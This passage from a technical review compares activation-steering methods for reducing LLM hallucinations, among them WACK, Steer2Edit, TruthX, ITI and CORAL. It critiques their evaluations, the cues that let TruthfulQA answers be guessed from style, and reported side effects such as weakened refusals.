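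Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) replaces a model's MLPs with a larger network trained to imitate them, whose units, called *features*, are easier to interpret than individual neurons. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it identifies a circuit that leads the model to decline questions by default. Features that respond to familiar names, such as "Michael Jordan", inhibit this circuit, so the model answers. The model can invent an answer when it recognises a name, such as that of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, but lacks the particular fact requested, because the familiar name has already inhibited the refusal circuit.

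If this account is right, some hallucinations begin when the model determines whether to answer, before it determines which answer is correct. The link Gao and colleagues found between H-Neurons and compliance also suggests this. An edit to MLPs could then prevent a false statement without improving recall, by keeping the refusal active when the model recognises only the name. This would work even for facts missing from the weights, which steering towards the right answer can't recover.

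## Which component should be edited, and when?

ITI and TruthX differ in too many ways for their scores to show which component is the better target. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of edit to head outputs, attention-block outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream in turn. Each edit adds $\alpha d$ to the vector $v$ that a component produces, where $d$ is a steering vector, by default the mass-mean direction. They call their framework WACK, short for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge". Most experiments used Llama-2-7B, and some used Goat-7B, a fine-tuned version of it.

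### Judging steering on known answers

A steering vector doesn't add facts to the model, so Simhi and colleagues argue that a test of steering should include only questions whose answers the model knows. To find those questions, they sampled five responses to each candidate question and counted how many contained the correct answer.

| Right answers out of five | Category | What they expect of steering |
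|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unknown | Cannot help without outside knowledge |
| 1 to 3 | Uncertain | Unlikely to help, and the model might do better to abstain |
| 4 or 5 | Known | May recover the right answer |

WACK keeps only the known questions, but five samples are a rough test of knowledge. A model that answers a question correctly 30% of the time will get all five samples wrong in about 17% of tests, and WACK will then count the answer as unknown. Sampling also misses facts that the model almost never writes, like those Gekhman and colleagues found with probes.

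In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) tested whether errors on known questions are easier to correct. They sorted questions more strictly, generating six answers to each and keeping only those with six right answers (known) or none (unknown). They used four kinds of altered prompt to make the models err on known questions, then put an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" in front of the prompt. Across three models and two datasets, the instruction corrected 9% to 51% of the errors on known questions, but only 0.8% to 3.2% of those on unknown ones.

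Part of this gap follows from how they chose the questions. A model that has failed a question six times out of six will rarely succeed on the next attempt. On a known question, the model had answered correctly six times before the prompt changed, so almost any further change might restore the right answer. One of the four altered prompts already contained an instruction, in varied wordings, to be factual and precise. Adding nearly the same instruction again corrected 17% to 34% of the errors made under that prompt. The instruction's meaning is unlikely to explain these corrections, since the model had already been given it. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead would show how many of these errors disappear after any change to the prompt.

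The result still supports the claim that a lightweight intervention helps little with facts the model lacks. Restricting the test to known answers makes sense if the aim is to find which component gives access to stored facts.

The restriction is less suitable for judging whether an edit is worth using, because a deployed edit affects every question. In WACK's closed-book data for Llama-2-7B, only 1,451 of 16,310 questions (9%) count as errors despite knowledge. An edit could correct some of those but make other answers worse. It could also turn invented answers to unknown questions into refusals, a benefit that a test on known questions would miss. Simhi and colleagues therefore also tested a mixture weighted to match the full datasets. The components compared similarly on that mixture, but the differences were smaller.

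### How WACK makes a model err

For the closed-book set, WACK takes questions from TriviaQA and gives each to the model in two prompts. One prompt begins with three example questions and their correct answers. The other begins with three examples with wrong answers, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H. After such examples, Llama-2-7B may answer "Green" when asked which colour lies between red and yellow.

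WACK then compares how highly the model ranks the right answer in the two prompts. If the rank is the same, the example counts as grounded. If the false examples worsen the rank and the model answered correctly after the true ones, the example counts as a hallucination. WACK discards the rest.

The misleading prompt labels each false answer "wrong answer:" and ends with the same label for the model to continue. "Green" is then a sensible continuation, and a model might write it precisely because it knows the answer is orange. An edit that restores "Orange" makes the model disregard both the label and the pattern of the examples. This may involve some of the same machinery as avoiding an ordinary mistake, but it is an odd way to test for that.

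The open-book set comes from *DisentQA*, a dataset of questions paired with passages that contradict the answers models have usually memorised. One question is how many chromosomes a human diploid cell has. The memorised answer is 46, but the altered passage gives 2. WACK keeps a question if the model, without the passage, gives the memorised answer at least four times out of five. It then labels the example by which of the two answers the model ranks higher when given the passage.

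In the open-book set, the true answer "46" counts as the hallucination because the passage contradicts it. An edit therefore scores well on the closed-book test if it brings the model back to what it memorised, and on the open-book test if it moves the model away from that. WACK computes separate vectors for the two sets. Detectors trained on one set did poorly on the other, which suggests that the two kinds of error look different inside the model.

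### Do induced errors resemble ordinary ones?

The four prompts in the follow-up range from harmless to openly misleading. The table gives the share of known questions that the models answered wrongly with each prompt, as a range across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Prompt | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be factual | 4.0–5.3 | 8.2–11.9 |
| Request in the voice of a made-up person | 4.1–5.9 | 9.0–12.6 |
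| Story about a weak student in a hard test, with typing errors | 4.2–6.4 | 9.0–13.9 |
| Three false example answers | 10.6–18.3 | 15.7–23.5 |

Models can get known facts wrong even when the prompt contains no false statements. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal after ordinary examples, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be factual. This test is closer to normal use than WACK's original setup, which used false examples. The false examples caused between 1.3 and 4 times as many errors as the factual instruction, so many of those errors probably have a cause that is absent in normal use.

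The errors overlap only partly. The same model failed on different questions under different prompts, and different models failed on different questions, even among those that both had the knowledge to answer. But the errors seem to have something in common inside the model, because a linear detector trained on errors from the false examples could also detect errors from the student story. In a middle layer, it was on average only about 5 points less accurate than a detector trained on the student story itself.

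Errors from false examples are also easier to recognise. Simhi and colleagues trained classifiers to separate right answers, errors despite knowledge and errors from ignorance. With the false examples, accuracy in the highest layer was 60% to 70%, compared with about 50% for the other prompts and 33% for guessing. A detector, and perhaps a steering vector, may therefore perform better on WACK's closed-book set than on ordinary mistakes.

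*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) provides evidence that models can be confident in a wrong answer despite knowing the right one. With one of the paper's prompts, about 20% of Mistral's hallucinations were above a certainty threshold of 0.5, measured by probability. The paper also reports such confident errors in instruction-tuned and larger models. Other errors despite knowledge might be close calls, where two answers are about equally likely and a small change to the prompt changes which one the model gives. The confident errors are presumably harder to correct with a small edit than these close calls are.

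### Vectors from before or after the answer

Random Peek only reduces the mismatch between where ITI learns its vectors and where it adds them. WACK avoids it with *pre-answer* vectors, recorded at the end of the prompt and labelled by what the model goes on to do. If $G$ is the set of prompts that lead to a grounded answer and $H$ the set that lead to a hallucination, then

$$d_{\text{pre}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{q \in G} v(q) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H} v(q)$$

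A *post-answer* vector uses $v(q, a)$ instead, recorded after the answer $a$.

The drawback of this approach is that $G$ and $H$ contain different questions. TruthfulQA has true and false answers to the same question, so subtracting the averages cancels much of the question's content. With pre-answer vectors, any general difference in topic or difficulty between $G$ and $H$ becomes part of the steering vector.

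On the open-book set, the pre-answer vectors still worked better. The two versions were about equally good at making the model rank the passage's answer above the memorised one, but with pre-answer vectors the model wrote the passage's answer more often and had lower perplexity. Detection worked better with the answer attached, so the position where truth is easiest to detect isn't the best place to learn an edit. Detectors given the answer were more than 90% accurate in most layers, well above their accuracy on the prompt alone.

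Simhi and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector only on the open-book set. Their follow-up offers indirect evidence for closed-book questions. They trained detectors on the model's state at the end of ready-made answers, some right and some deliberately false, which is roughly the kind of data ITI uses. They then tested whether these detectors could predict from the prompt alone that Mistral was about to err on a question whose answer it knew. The detectors did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, while detectors trained on the state before the answer were clearly useful. The model's state at the end of a finished answer seems to be a poor guide to its state when it starts to answer, though this result is about detection, not steering.

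### Editing every input, or only some

*Static* intervention edits the same components for every input. In WACK, these are the five layers, or the 50 heads, with the most accurate detectors. *Dynamic* intervention edits a component only if its detector was more than 65% accurate on validation data and classifies the current input as a likely hallucination. The purpose is to avoid editing when the model is about to answer correctly.

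The table gives results for Llama-2-7B at $\alpha = 5$, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the share of responses that give the desired answer within 20 tokens and, for the open-book set, do not also give the memorised answer. Perplexity is measured on the openings of 100 Wikipedia articles, and lower is better.

| Edit | Closed-book accuracy (%) | Closed-book perplexity | Open-book accuracy (%) | Open-book perplexity |
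|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.42 | 8.39 | 8.25 | 8.39 |
| Attention block, static | 57.00 | 8.33 | 23.00 | 8.97 |
| Attention block, dynamic | 55.58 | 8.38 | 20.25 | 11.04 |
| MLP, static | 50.08 | 8.62 | 12.42 | 9.78 |
| MLP, dynamic | 49.42 | 8.49 | 10.08 | 29.45 |
| Heads, static | 51.42 | 8.37 | 11.17 | 8.64 |
| Heads, dynamic | 49.75 | 8.39 | 20.58 | 10.53 |
| Residual stream, static | 13.92 | 86.10 | 0.50 | 2465.40 |
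| Residual stream, dynamic | 62.17 | 8.52 | 13.92 | 59.27 |

The closed-book baseline is close to 50% by construction, because the false examples had misled the model on half of the 400 test questions. If an edit leaves the right answers intact, each percentage point it gains represents 2% of the induced errors corrected. On that assumption, dynamic editing of the residual stream corrected about a quarter of them, static editing of attention blocks 15%, static editing of heads 4%, and static editing of MLPs about 1%. Results varied quite a lot between runs, with a spread of 3.7 points for static attention and 2.6 for static MLPs, so the exact size of static attention's lead over static MLPs is uncertain.

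Static editing did slightly better than dynamic editing on both sets when applied to attention and MLPs, but it did very badly on the residual stream. When asked who designed Princess Elizabeth's wedding dress in 1947, the model answered "1947" with static editing but correctly named Norman Hartnell with dynamic editing. On some open-book questions, static editing made the model repeat the word "The".

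Comparing only how the model ranks candidate answers would miss these failures. With static editing of the residual stream, the model ranked the passage's answer higher in 81% of cases on the open-book set, the best result of any edit. But it wrote that answer only 0.5% of the time. MC1 is also a ranking score, so a gain on MC1 alone doesn't show that the edited model can still write a usable answer.

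Dynamic editing may have improved the residual-stream results by leaving alone the inputs that needed no correction. But it also changes how many layers are edited, and fewer edits would do less damage even if they were chosen at random. Comparing it with a random trigger that fires equally often would separate the two explanations.

The balanced test set also makes dynamic editing look better than it would in normal use, where far fewer than half of the answers to known questions are wrong. Suppose that a model answers 5% of them wrongly, as in the milder TriviaQA prompts, and that a detector correctly classifies 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 285 of the 950 right ones. Almost nine in ten edits would be applied to answers that were already right, so the edit has to be nearly harmless.

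### Why recommend attention?

Simhi and colleagues recommend editing attention blocks with pre-answer vectors, even though the residual stream had the best closed-book score. One reason is that attention edits helped on both sets with few side effects, while dynamic editing of the residual stream gained less than 6 points on the open-book set and raised perplexity sevenfold. Attention was also less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ increased on the closed-book set, accuracy with residual edits eventually fell and perplexity rose quickly, but accuracy with attention edits continued to improve without raising perplexity.

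These are good reasons for a general default. They are weaker for someone who only wants to reduce parametric hallucinations, because the costly failures of dynamic residual editing occurred on the open-book set. On closed-book questions, it beat static attention by 5 points and raised perplexity only from 8.39 to 8.52. The results for Goat-7B, which used dynamic editing throughout, favour the residual stream even more:

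| Component | Closed-book gain, Llama-2-7B (points) | Closed-book gain, Goat-7B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block | 6.2 | 9.3 |
| MLP | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Heads | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Residual stream | 12.8 | 23.6 |

Goat's perplexity was 11.07 after the residual edit, practically the same as the 11.12 without editing. The MLP edit helped Goat as much as the attention edit helped Llama-2, so even in this study MLP edits were sometimes useful.

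There is a problem with the comparison itself, because the same $\alpha$ doesn't mean an edit of the same size. Because every layer adds to the residual stream and all the prompts end with the same token, the mass-mean direction for the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$d_{\text{res}}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell}\big(d_{\text{attn}}^{k} + d_{\text{mlp}}^{k}\big)$$

At layer 20, the residual-stream direction is the sum of the directions of 20 attention blocks and 20 MLPs. Unless these directions largely cancel, editing the residual stream at $\alpha = 5$ makes a much larger change than editing one block. That could explain why the residual-stream edit scores high when the detector limits it but collapses without that limit.

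In Llama-2-7B, the block edit also covers more heads than the static head edit, which may partly explain its lead. The five edited attention blocks contain 160 heads, while the head edit changes only 50.

In dynamic mode, the accuracy threshold limits how many places can be edited. When Simhi and colleagues raised it from 65% to 70% on the closed-book validation data, the scores for attention, MLPs and heads were all exactly 50%, the same as with no edit. Presumably, no detector for these components met the higher threshold. Even at 65%, some of them may have received very few edits, which would explain why the heads' perplexity stayed at 8.39. A fairer test would tune each component separately so that all the edits raised perplexity by the same amount, then compare accuracy.

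The choice of direction can also change how the components rank. ITI gained much more from mass-mean vectors than from its probes' weights. WACK compared mass-mean directions with its classifier's directions, using vectors of equal length and dynamic editing. On closed-book questions, the mass-mean direction was again better for the residual stream (62.2% against 53.0%) and for attention (55.6% against 50.2%), with little difference elsewhere. On open-book questions, switching from the mass-mean direction to the classifier's raised the residual stream's accuracy from 13.9% to 25.4% and cut its perplexity from 59 to 21. That accuracy is higher than that of any attention edit, but the perplexity is still more than twice the unedited model's.

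### Attention and MLP edits in Steer2Edit

Steer2Edit avoids some of these problems. Sun and colleagues worked with the model's own mistakes on TruthfulQA instead of induced ones, and adjusted the amount of editing separately for heads and MLP neurons. The method turns each component's cosine score $g$ into the strength of its weight edit:

$$\lambda = \operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{\max(|g| - \rho\beta,\; 0)}{\rho\,(1-\beta)}$$

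where $\rho$ is a penalty on editing and $\beta$ controls how few components receive an edit. With $\rho = 0.4$ and $\beta = 0.8$, for example, a head with a score of 0.40 gets $\lambda = 1$, one with 0.30 gets no edit, and one with −0.36 gets $\lambda = -0.5$, which weakens its contribution along the truth direction.

They kept $\beta$ fixed and varied $\rho$ for the heads with all MLP edits switched off, then varied $\rho$ for the MLP neurons with all head edits switched off. On both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, editing only heads made the models prefer true answers more often than editing only MLP neurons did, and the two reduced performance on unrelated tasks by similar amounts. In a first search on Gemma, MLP edits had so little effect on truthfulness that the final search did not include them.

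The best edit raised Llama-3-8B's preference for true answers from 40.3% to 53.1%, but lowered its average score on commonsense, programming and maths questions from 65.8% to 62.7%. The directions came from answers that another language model had labelled true or false, but the gain doesn't depend on that model's labels. When Sun and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to label the answers instead, it disagreed with the first model on 16% of them, yet the preference for true answers still rose to 50.6% and the average on the other tasks was 66.3%.

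This agrees with WACK's result for Llama-2-7B, even though it comes from different models and a different kind of edit. But the truthfulness score only measures how a model ranks answers, and WACK's open-book results show how far that ranking can differ from what the model writes. The scores on the other tasks at least rule out a collapse like the one caused by the static residual edit.

### Can the weak MLP results be squared with TruthX?

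At first sight, TruthX's success with edits that include MLP outputs conflicts with both comparisons. However, the three methods change a component's output in different ways:

| Method | Shift in the component's output | How it varies with the input |
|---|---|---|
| WACK | $\alpha\, d$ | Not at all, except that dynamic editing can switch it off |
| Steer2Edit | $\lambda\, \hat{v}\,(\hat{k} \cdot h)$ | The size and sign vary along one fixed line |
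| TruthX | $\alpha\,[D(s, t+\delta) - D(s, t-\delta)]$ | The size and direction both vary |

In the second row, $\hat{v}$ is the truth direction, $h$ is the component's current input, and $\hat{k}$ is the input direction to which the component's output along $\hat{v}$ is most sensitive.

A fixed vector can fail even when a component's output clearly distinguishes true answers from false ones. Suppose that one number in an MLP's output is 1 for false answers and 2 for true ones on half of the questions, and −1 for false answers and −2 for true ones on the other half. The average is zero for both true and false answers, so the mass-mean direction is zero and WACK's edit would do nothing. A trained network like TruthX's could learn an edit that depends on the current value, pushing 1 up to 2 and −1 down to −2. MLP outputs may often be like this, since they supply facts about particular subjects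 and the right correction for one subject may not suit another. Neither WACK nor Steer2Edit tests this.

TruthX may simply owe its success to its attention edits, which its ablations never tested on their own. The tasks also differ, and TruthX gained almost nothing on TriviaQA, the source of the questions in WACK's closed-book set.

WACK and Steer2Edit are therefore evidence against simple MLP edits along an average direction, but they can't rule out learned edits. To test learned edits, one could train TruthX's auto-encoder separately on ten attention blocks, ten MLPs, and a mixture of ten, then compare the written answers on TruthfulQA and on questions that the model gets wrong under an ordinary prompt despite knowing the answer. If the MLP version corrected errors that the attention version missed, that would be the first good reason to edit MLP outputs for truthfulness.

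## Do the gains hold on other models and tasks, and what do they cost?

Before any editing, Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 58.6% on True\*Info in the Truth Forest paper and 31.9% in the TruthX paper, a gap of almost 27 points on the same benchmark.

### Why scores from different papers can't be ranked

Most of this gap must come from how many answers counted as true. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so it can't exceed either. In the TruthX evaluation, only 37.0% of the unedited model's answers were true, so its score couldn't have been higher than that. In the Truth Forest evaluation, at least 58.6% must have been true.

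Such a gap could come from a more lenient judge or from a different prompt, such as one that invites the model to reply "I have no comment". With GPT-4 as the judge, Wang and colleagues measured 44.6% for the same unedited model, roughly halfway between the two figures. Giving both judges the same saved answers would separate the causes, because any remaining difference would come from the judge.

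The baseline also affects which method looks better:

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Truth Forest | TruthX |
|---|---|---|
| Score after editing (%) | 76.7 | 65.5 |
| Gain (points) | 18.1 | 33.6 |
| Score after editing, divided by baseline | 1.31 | 2.05 |
| Share of the gap to 100% that the edit closed (%) | 44 | 49 |

Truth Forest has the higher final score, TruthX has the larger gain, and both close about the same share of the gap to a perfect score. Only a test of both methods under the same protocol can rank them. Zhang and colleagues ran such a test and found that TruthX led by 11 points, but they also developed TruthX.

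Comparing different families of methods is harder still. In an example from Huang, adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy by 47.0 points on FreshQA, a question set that includes facts that change over time. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's True\*Info by 11.8 points. The difference between these gains doesn't measure search's advantage over steering, because the models, questions and scoring all differ, and search supplies facts the model may lack. Huang also points out that testing a method at several strengths, with a limit on how much general ability the model may lose, reveals trade-offs that can't be seen at a single setting.

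### Guessing the answers without the question

Even within one protocol, a higher score on TruthfulQA may not mean a model is more truthful. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory get 79.6% on the multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Many wrong options are paraphrases of each other. If two options for the meaning of "Puff the Magic Dragon" are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer. In practice, eliminating such options and picking the odd one out got about two thirds of the questions right, compared with 22% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 95.5% with 256 examples in its prompt, but it may have picked up some of these patterns from the examples.

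This trick works only when the model is shown all the options at once. The benchmark's creators explain in their reply, *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, that they originally computed the probability of each answer separately and took the highest. ITI and its successors compute MC1 the same way. The model therefore can't compare the options, so this criticism doesn't apply to their scores.

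The creators also released a version with only two options per question, which they tried to match with each other in format and length. Nearly all models did better on this version, but that is weak evidence for the creators' view that the extra options hadn't been helping, because guessing alone scores 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six.

Differences in style between the true and false reference answers matter more for steering. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) tested how well style alone predicts whether an answer is true in the two-option version. It used a classifier given only six surface features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, number of negations, amount of hedging, length in words, average token length, and variety of vocabulary. Without the questions, the classifier was right on 68.9% of 1,580 answers, half of them true. Negation was the most useful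 cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false answers.

A mass-mean direction learned from such answers will probably include this difference in style. Adding the direction would make the model more likely to start an answer with "No". That answer is often right when the question invites a misconception, so both True\*Info and MC1 could rise without any improvement in recall. On other questions, the same tendency could cause errors, perhaps including the wrong "no" that TruthX produced for the question about averages.

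The project also built a test set of 131 questions that reverses the usual cues, so the false answers are hedged or open with a negation and the true ones are plain statements. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA got 26.7% on this set, below the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on a cleaned subset of 476 questions, it got 45.0%, so cleaning removed much of the bias but not all of it.

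Fourteen open models ranked in nearly the same order on the cleaned subset of TruthfulQA as on the full set (rank correlation 0.915). TruthfulQA may therefore be adequate for comparing unedited models even if it is a poor source of steering vectors. Learning ITI's vectors from the cleaned subset would show how much of ITI's gain depends on these cues.

### Do truth probes work on other datasets?

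If a direction learned from TruthfulQA represents truth in general, a probe that uses it should also identify true answers in other datasets. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the attention-head outputs of Llama-2-7B-Chat, using eight other datasets that covered short factual questions, summaries and sentence completion.

| Method | TruthfulQA (%) | Eight other datasets (%) |
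|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA | 82.3 | 54.4 |
| Mass-mean, trained on TruthfulQA | 77.1 | 50.7 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 63.0 | 63.3 |
| Logistic regression, trained on 41 datasets | – | 69.2 |
| Mass-mean, trained on 41 datasets | – | 70.5 |

The probes trained on TruthfulQA did little better than guessing on the other datasets, and worse than asking the model. Taken at face value, this result means the mass-mean direction from TruthfulQA is useless elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with ITI's small gains on Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

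The probe's cutoff may explain part of this. Liu and colleagues classify an answer as true if $\theta \cdot h$ is positive. Suppose that on a new dataset this value is 5 for every true answer and 3 for every false one. The direction separates them perfectly, but the probe classifies them all as true and scores 50%. Steering uses only the direction, so it can still help on a dataset where the probe fails. Measuring how often true answers get higher values than false ones would show whether this happened.

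Training on 41 datasets raised accuracy to about 70%, even though none of them shared a task type with the test sets. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. The mass-mean probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model it reached 73.9%, only 1.2 points better than asking the model.

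These results suggest that part of the truth signal is common to many tasks. But GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several of the datasets, including TriviaQA, so differences in style may have contributed to these results too. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether steering with the more general directions works better.

Using only answers that the model wrote itself removes the difference in authorship. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) first reproduced an older result on Llama-2-7B. On topics left out of its training, a small neural network trained on a middle layer's activations could distinguish true statements from false ones, such as "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34", about 83% of the time. With more plausible false statements, its accuracy was 77% at best.

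They then asked the model a set of TriviaQA questions ten times each and kept those it answered correctly about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers in the same layer were right only 59% of the time. This is a severe test because the model is unsure about all these questions. WACK would class many of them as uncertain, and its developers don't expect steering to help with such questions. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and any mistakes it made would also have lowered the measured accuracy.

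Even so, the result is discouraging. The model can produce the right answer to each of these questions, so a push towards truth could help if its internal vectors clearly separated right answers from wrong ones, but the probes found only a weak separation.

### No corrections in 42 settings

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested detection and steering on the same seven models, from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) to Qwen2.5-7B. They asked the models 500 TriviaQA questions, trained probes on the residual stream to predict wrong answers, and computed a mass-mean direction for the layer where the probe worked best. They then added this direction to that layer's residual stream at the last prompt token and let the model answer.

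They tried six strengths on each of seven models, and the edit didn't correct a single answer in any of the 42 settings. Judging by the models' accuracy, there were about 2,400 wrong answers to correct, so the edit failed more than 14,000 times across the six strengths.

A result of exactly zero is surprising, since even a random disturbance usually corrects a few answers by accident. The result was still zero when the models sampled their answers instead of always choosing the most likely token, although sampling alone should sometimes produce a right answer. The edit may have had almost no effect on the output, or the code may not have applied it properly. Counting how many answers changed at all would help distinguish these possibilities from a failure of the direction itself.

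The edit was very small compared with ITI's. ITI shifts 48 heads by 15 standard deviations at every generated token, while Roy and colleagues shifted one layer by at most 3 standard deviations at one token. Their edit could affect later tokens only through the keys and values that higher layers computed from the edited vector, or by changing earlier words in the answer. Roy and colleagues also tried editing the final layer, but no later layer uses its output, so that edit could directly affect only the first token of the answer.

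The experiment also didn't check whether the models knew the answers. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, and Pythia-160M 10%. These two models had probably never learned most of the facts they got wrong, so no truth direction could have corrected those answers. This explanation is weaker for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 64% right and must have nearly got some of the others right.

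The study therefore gives no direct evidence about editing head or MLP outputs. Stronger edits to the residual stream could still work, since dynamic editing in WACK corrected about a quarter of the errors that misleading examples caused. Roy and colleagues list interventions on attention heads, and at several layers or tokens, as untested.

The detection results are more informative. Roy and colleagues report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own words gave a higher AUC than the probe. For Pythia-6.9B, the paper's text gives the difference as 0.157, but its table shows 0.761 for confidence and 0.660 for the probe, a difference of 0.101.

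A probe has the advantage of working before the model writes anything, so a system could use it to decide when to look up a document or decline to answer. But its AUC at that point was only 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, so it would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

### ITI and few-shot prompting on newer models

Few-shot prompting already beat ITI on LLaMA-7B. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) compared the two on three newer chat models of about the same size, using only multiple-choice tests. Each cell below gives the accuracy with few-shot prompting, then the accuracy with ITI.

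| Benchmark | Mistral-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | DeepSeek-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 61.43 / 61.45 | 58.37 / 58.34 | 55.67 / 55.63 |
| MMLU | 61.34 / 59.02 | 73.19 / 70.42 | 50.84 / 48.91 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.71 / 66.69 | 84.68 / 78.61 | 70.52 / 63.80 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 81.23 / 74.43 | 77.56 / 71.07 | 76.43 / 70.03 |
| Math-MC | 44.89 / 27.55 | 56.78 / 34.85 | 39.95 / 24.52 |

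ITI did better in only one of the fifteen comparisons, by 0.02 points. On Math-MC, it scored 15 to 22 points lower than few-shot prompting. On MMLU, it scored 2 to 3 points lower, although Li and colleagues had found a gain of more than 4 points for LLaMA-7B.

However, ITI's accuracy as a percentage of few-shot accuracy is the same for all three models, at 96.2% on MMLU, 91.6% on HellaSwag and 61.4% on Math-MC. Separate measurements on three models would very rarely agree this closely, so the table may not contain three independent tests of ITI. Someone should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on it.

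CORAL itself leaves the model's internal vectors unchanged. For each option $j$ with probability $p_j$, it trains a small network to predict the error in that probability:

$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

where $y_j$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. The network's input is the average residual-stream vector over the tokens of the option. CORAL adjusts the predictions so that they sum to zero across the options, multiplies them by a strength $\gamma$, adds them to the model's probabilities, sets any negative results to zero, and rescales the total to one.

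Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, and the adjusted predictions are −0.15, 0.15, 0 and 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the new probabilities are 0.25, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.10, and the choice moves from the first option to the second.

On RACE, this method raised accuracy by 13 to 17 points over few-shot prompting. The gain was 1 to 3 points on MMLU and similar or smaller on CommonsenseQA. A network trained on questions from RACE and CommonsenseQA added 10 to 12 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in its training.

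The internal vectors therefore seem to contain information about the right option that the model's own ranking doesn't fully use. But CORAL needs a list of answers to choose from, so it can't help a model recall a name that isn't on the list. Its gains also don't show that changing the internal vectors would help.

### Steering an arithmetic search

Researchers can search for useful directions much more thoroughly in a small model trained from scratch. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on a number puzzle they call ChainSearch. The model has to combine some of six given numbers to reach a target, and can undo a step if it gets stuck.

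For example, the numbers might be 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, with a target of 425. If the model multiplies 6 by 75 to get 450, it can't reach the target without going back. Multiplying 10 by 50 gives 500, and subtracting 75 then solves the puzzle. Because a program can check every position, the researchers knew exactly when the model had gone wrong.

Linear probes on the model's internal vectors could predict whether its final answer would be correct. Their AUC was above chance early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 by the end. Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with three kinds of vector: the probe's weights, the mass-mean direction, and a vector trained directly to make correct final answers more likely. They tried different attention heads, MLP outputs, layers, tokens and steering strengths.

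No setting helped consistently. When they steered attention heads on 256 test puzzles, the trained vector and the mass-mean direction each corrected five wrong answers at best, while spoiling three and four right ones respectively. Adding the probe's direction to all 22 heads corrected three answers and spoiled seven. Steering at more points in the solution changed more answers, mostly for the worse. Unlike in Roy and colleagues' experiment, the edits clearly had an effect, since they also changed the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked.

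The probes may have predicted errors partly from how hard a puzzle was, and moving along a direction that reflects difficulty doesn't supply the missing step. The right step also depends on the numbers, so a fixed vector that favours 10 × 50 in this puzzle can't also favour the right multiplication in every other puzzle.

It is unclear how far this applies to factual recall. The model is tiny, and it has to search for an answer it hasn't memorised. Steering is easier in a large model that has already memorised the answer, because the vector only needs to raise that answer above the other candidates. ChainSearch is better evidence against the idea that steering can correct reasoning than against its use for facts the model has learned well.

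### Weaker refusals

Making a model more truthful can also make it less safe. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) applied ITI and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both methods improved its results on TruthfulQA but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Steering the model away from a "hallucination" direction that the researchers trained themselves had the same side effect, which became severe at high steering strengths.

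They explain this by suggesting that some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals, so changing these heads affects both behaviours. They propose a method for protecting the features involved in refusal, but it applies to fine-tuning and wouldn't make the current versions of ITI or TruthX safer.

The side effect varies between edits. When Gao and colleagues suppressed the MLP neurons that predicted hallucinations, the models became less willing to follow harmful instructions. Evasive answers are also a poor guide to safety. ITI made several models reply "I have no comment" to more factual questions, but refusing a harmful request seems to depend on something else.

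This is a particular concern when a developer stores ITI's shift in the model's bias terms, because the edit then applies to every request. A detector could restrict the edit to factual questions, but some harmful requests are also factual questions, so the detector would need to identify those too.

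## Why does work on the provided context read attention weights instead?

The methods described so far try to bring out knowledge the model has memorised. When the prompt already contains the correct facts, the model only has to use them. Chuang and colleagues developed Lookback Lens for this situation. They point out that most earlier methods dealt with answers given without a document and used hidden states (the vectors of the residual stream), MLP outputs or attention outputs. For errors about a supplied text, they proposed using attention weights, which provide "a human-meaningful measure of how much weight is given to the context".

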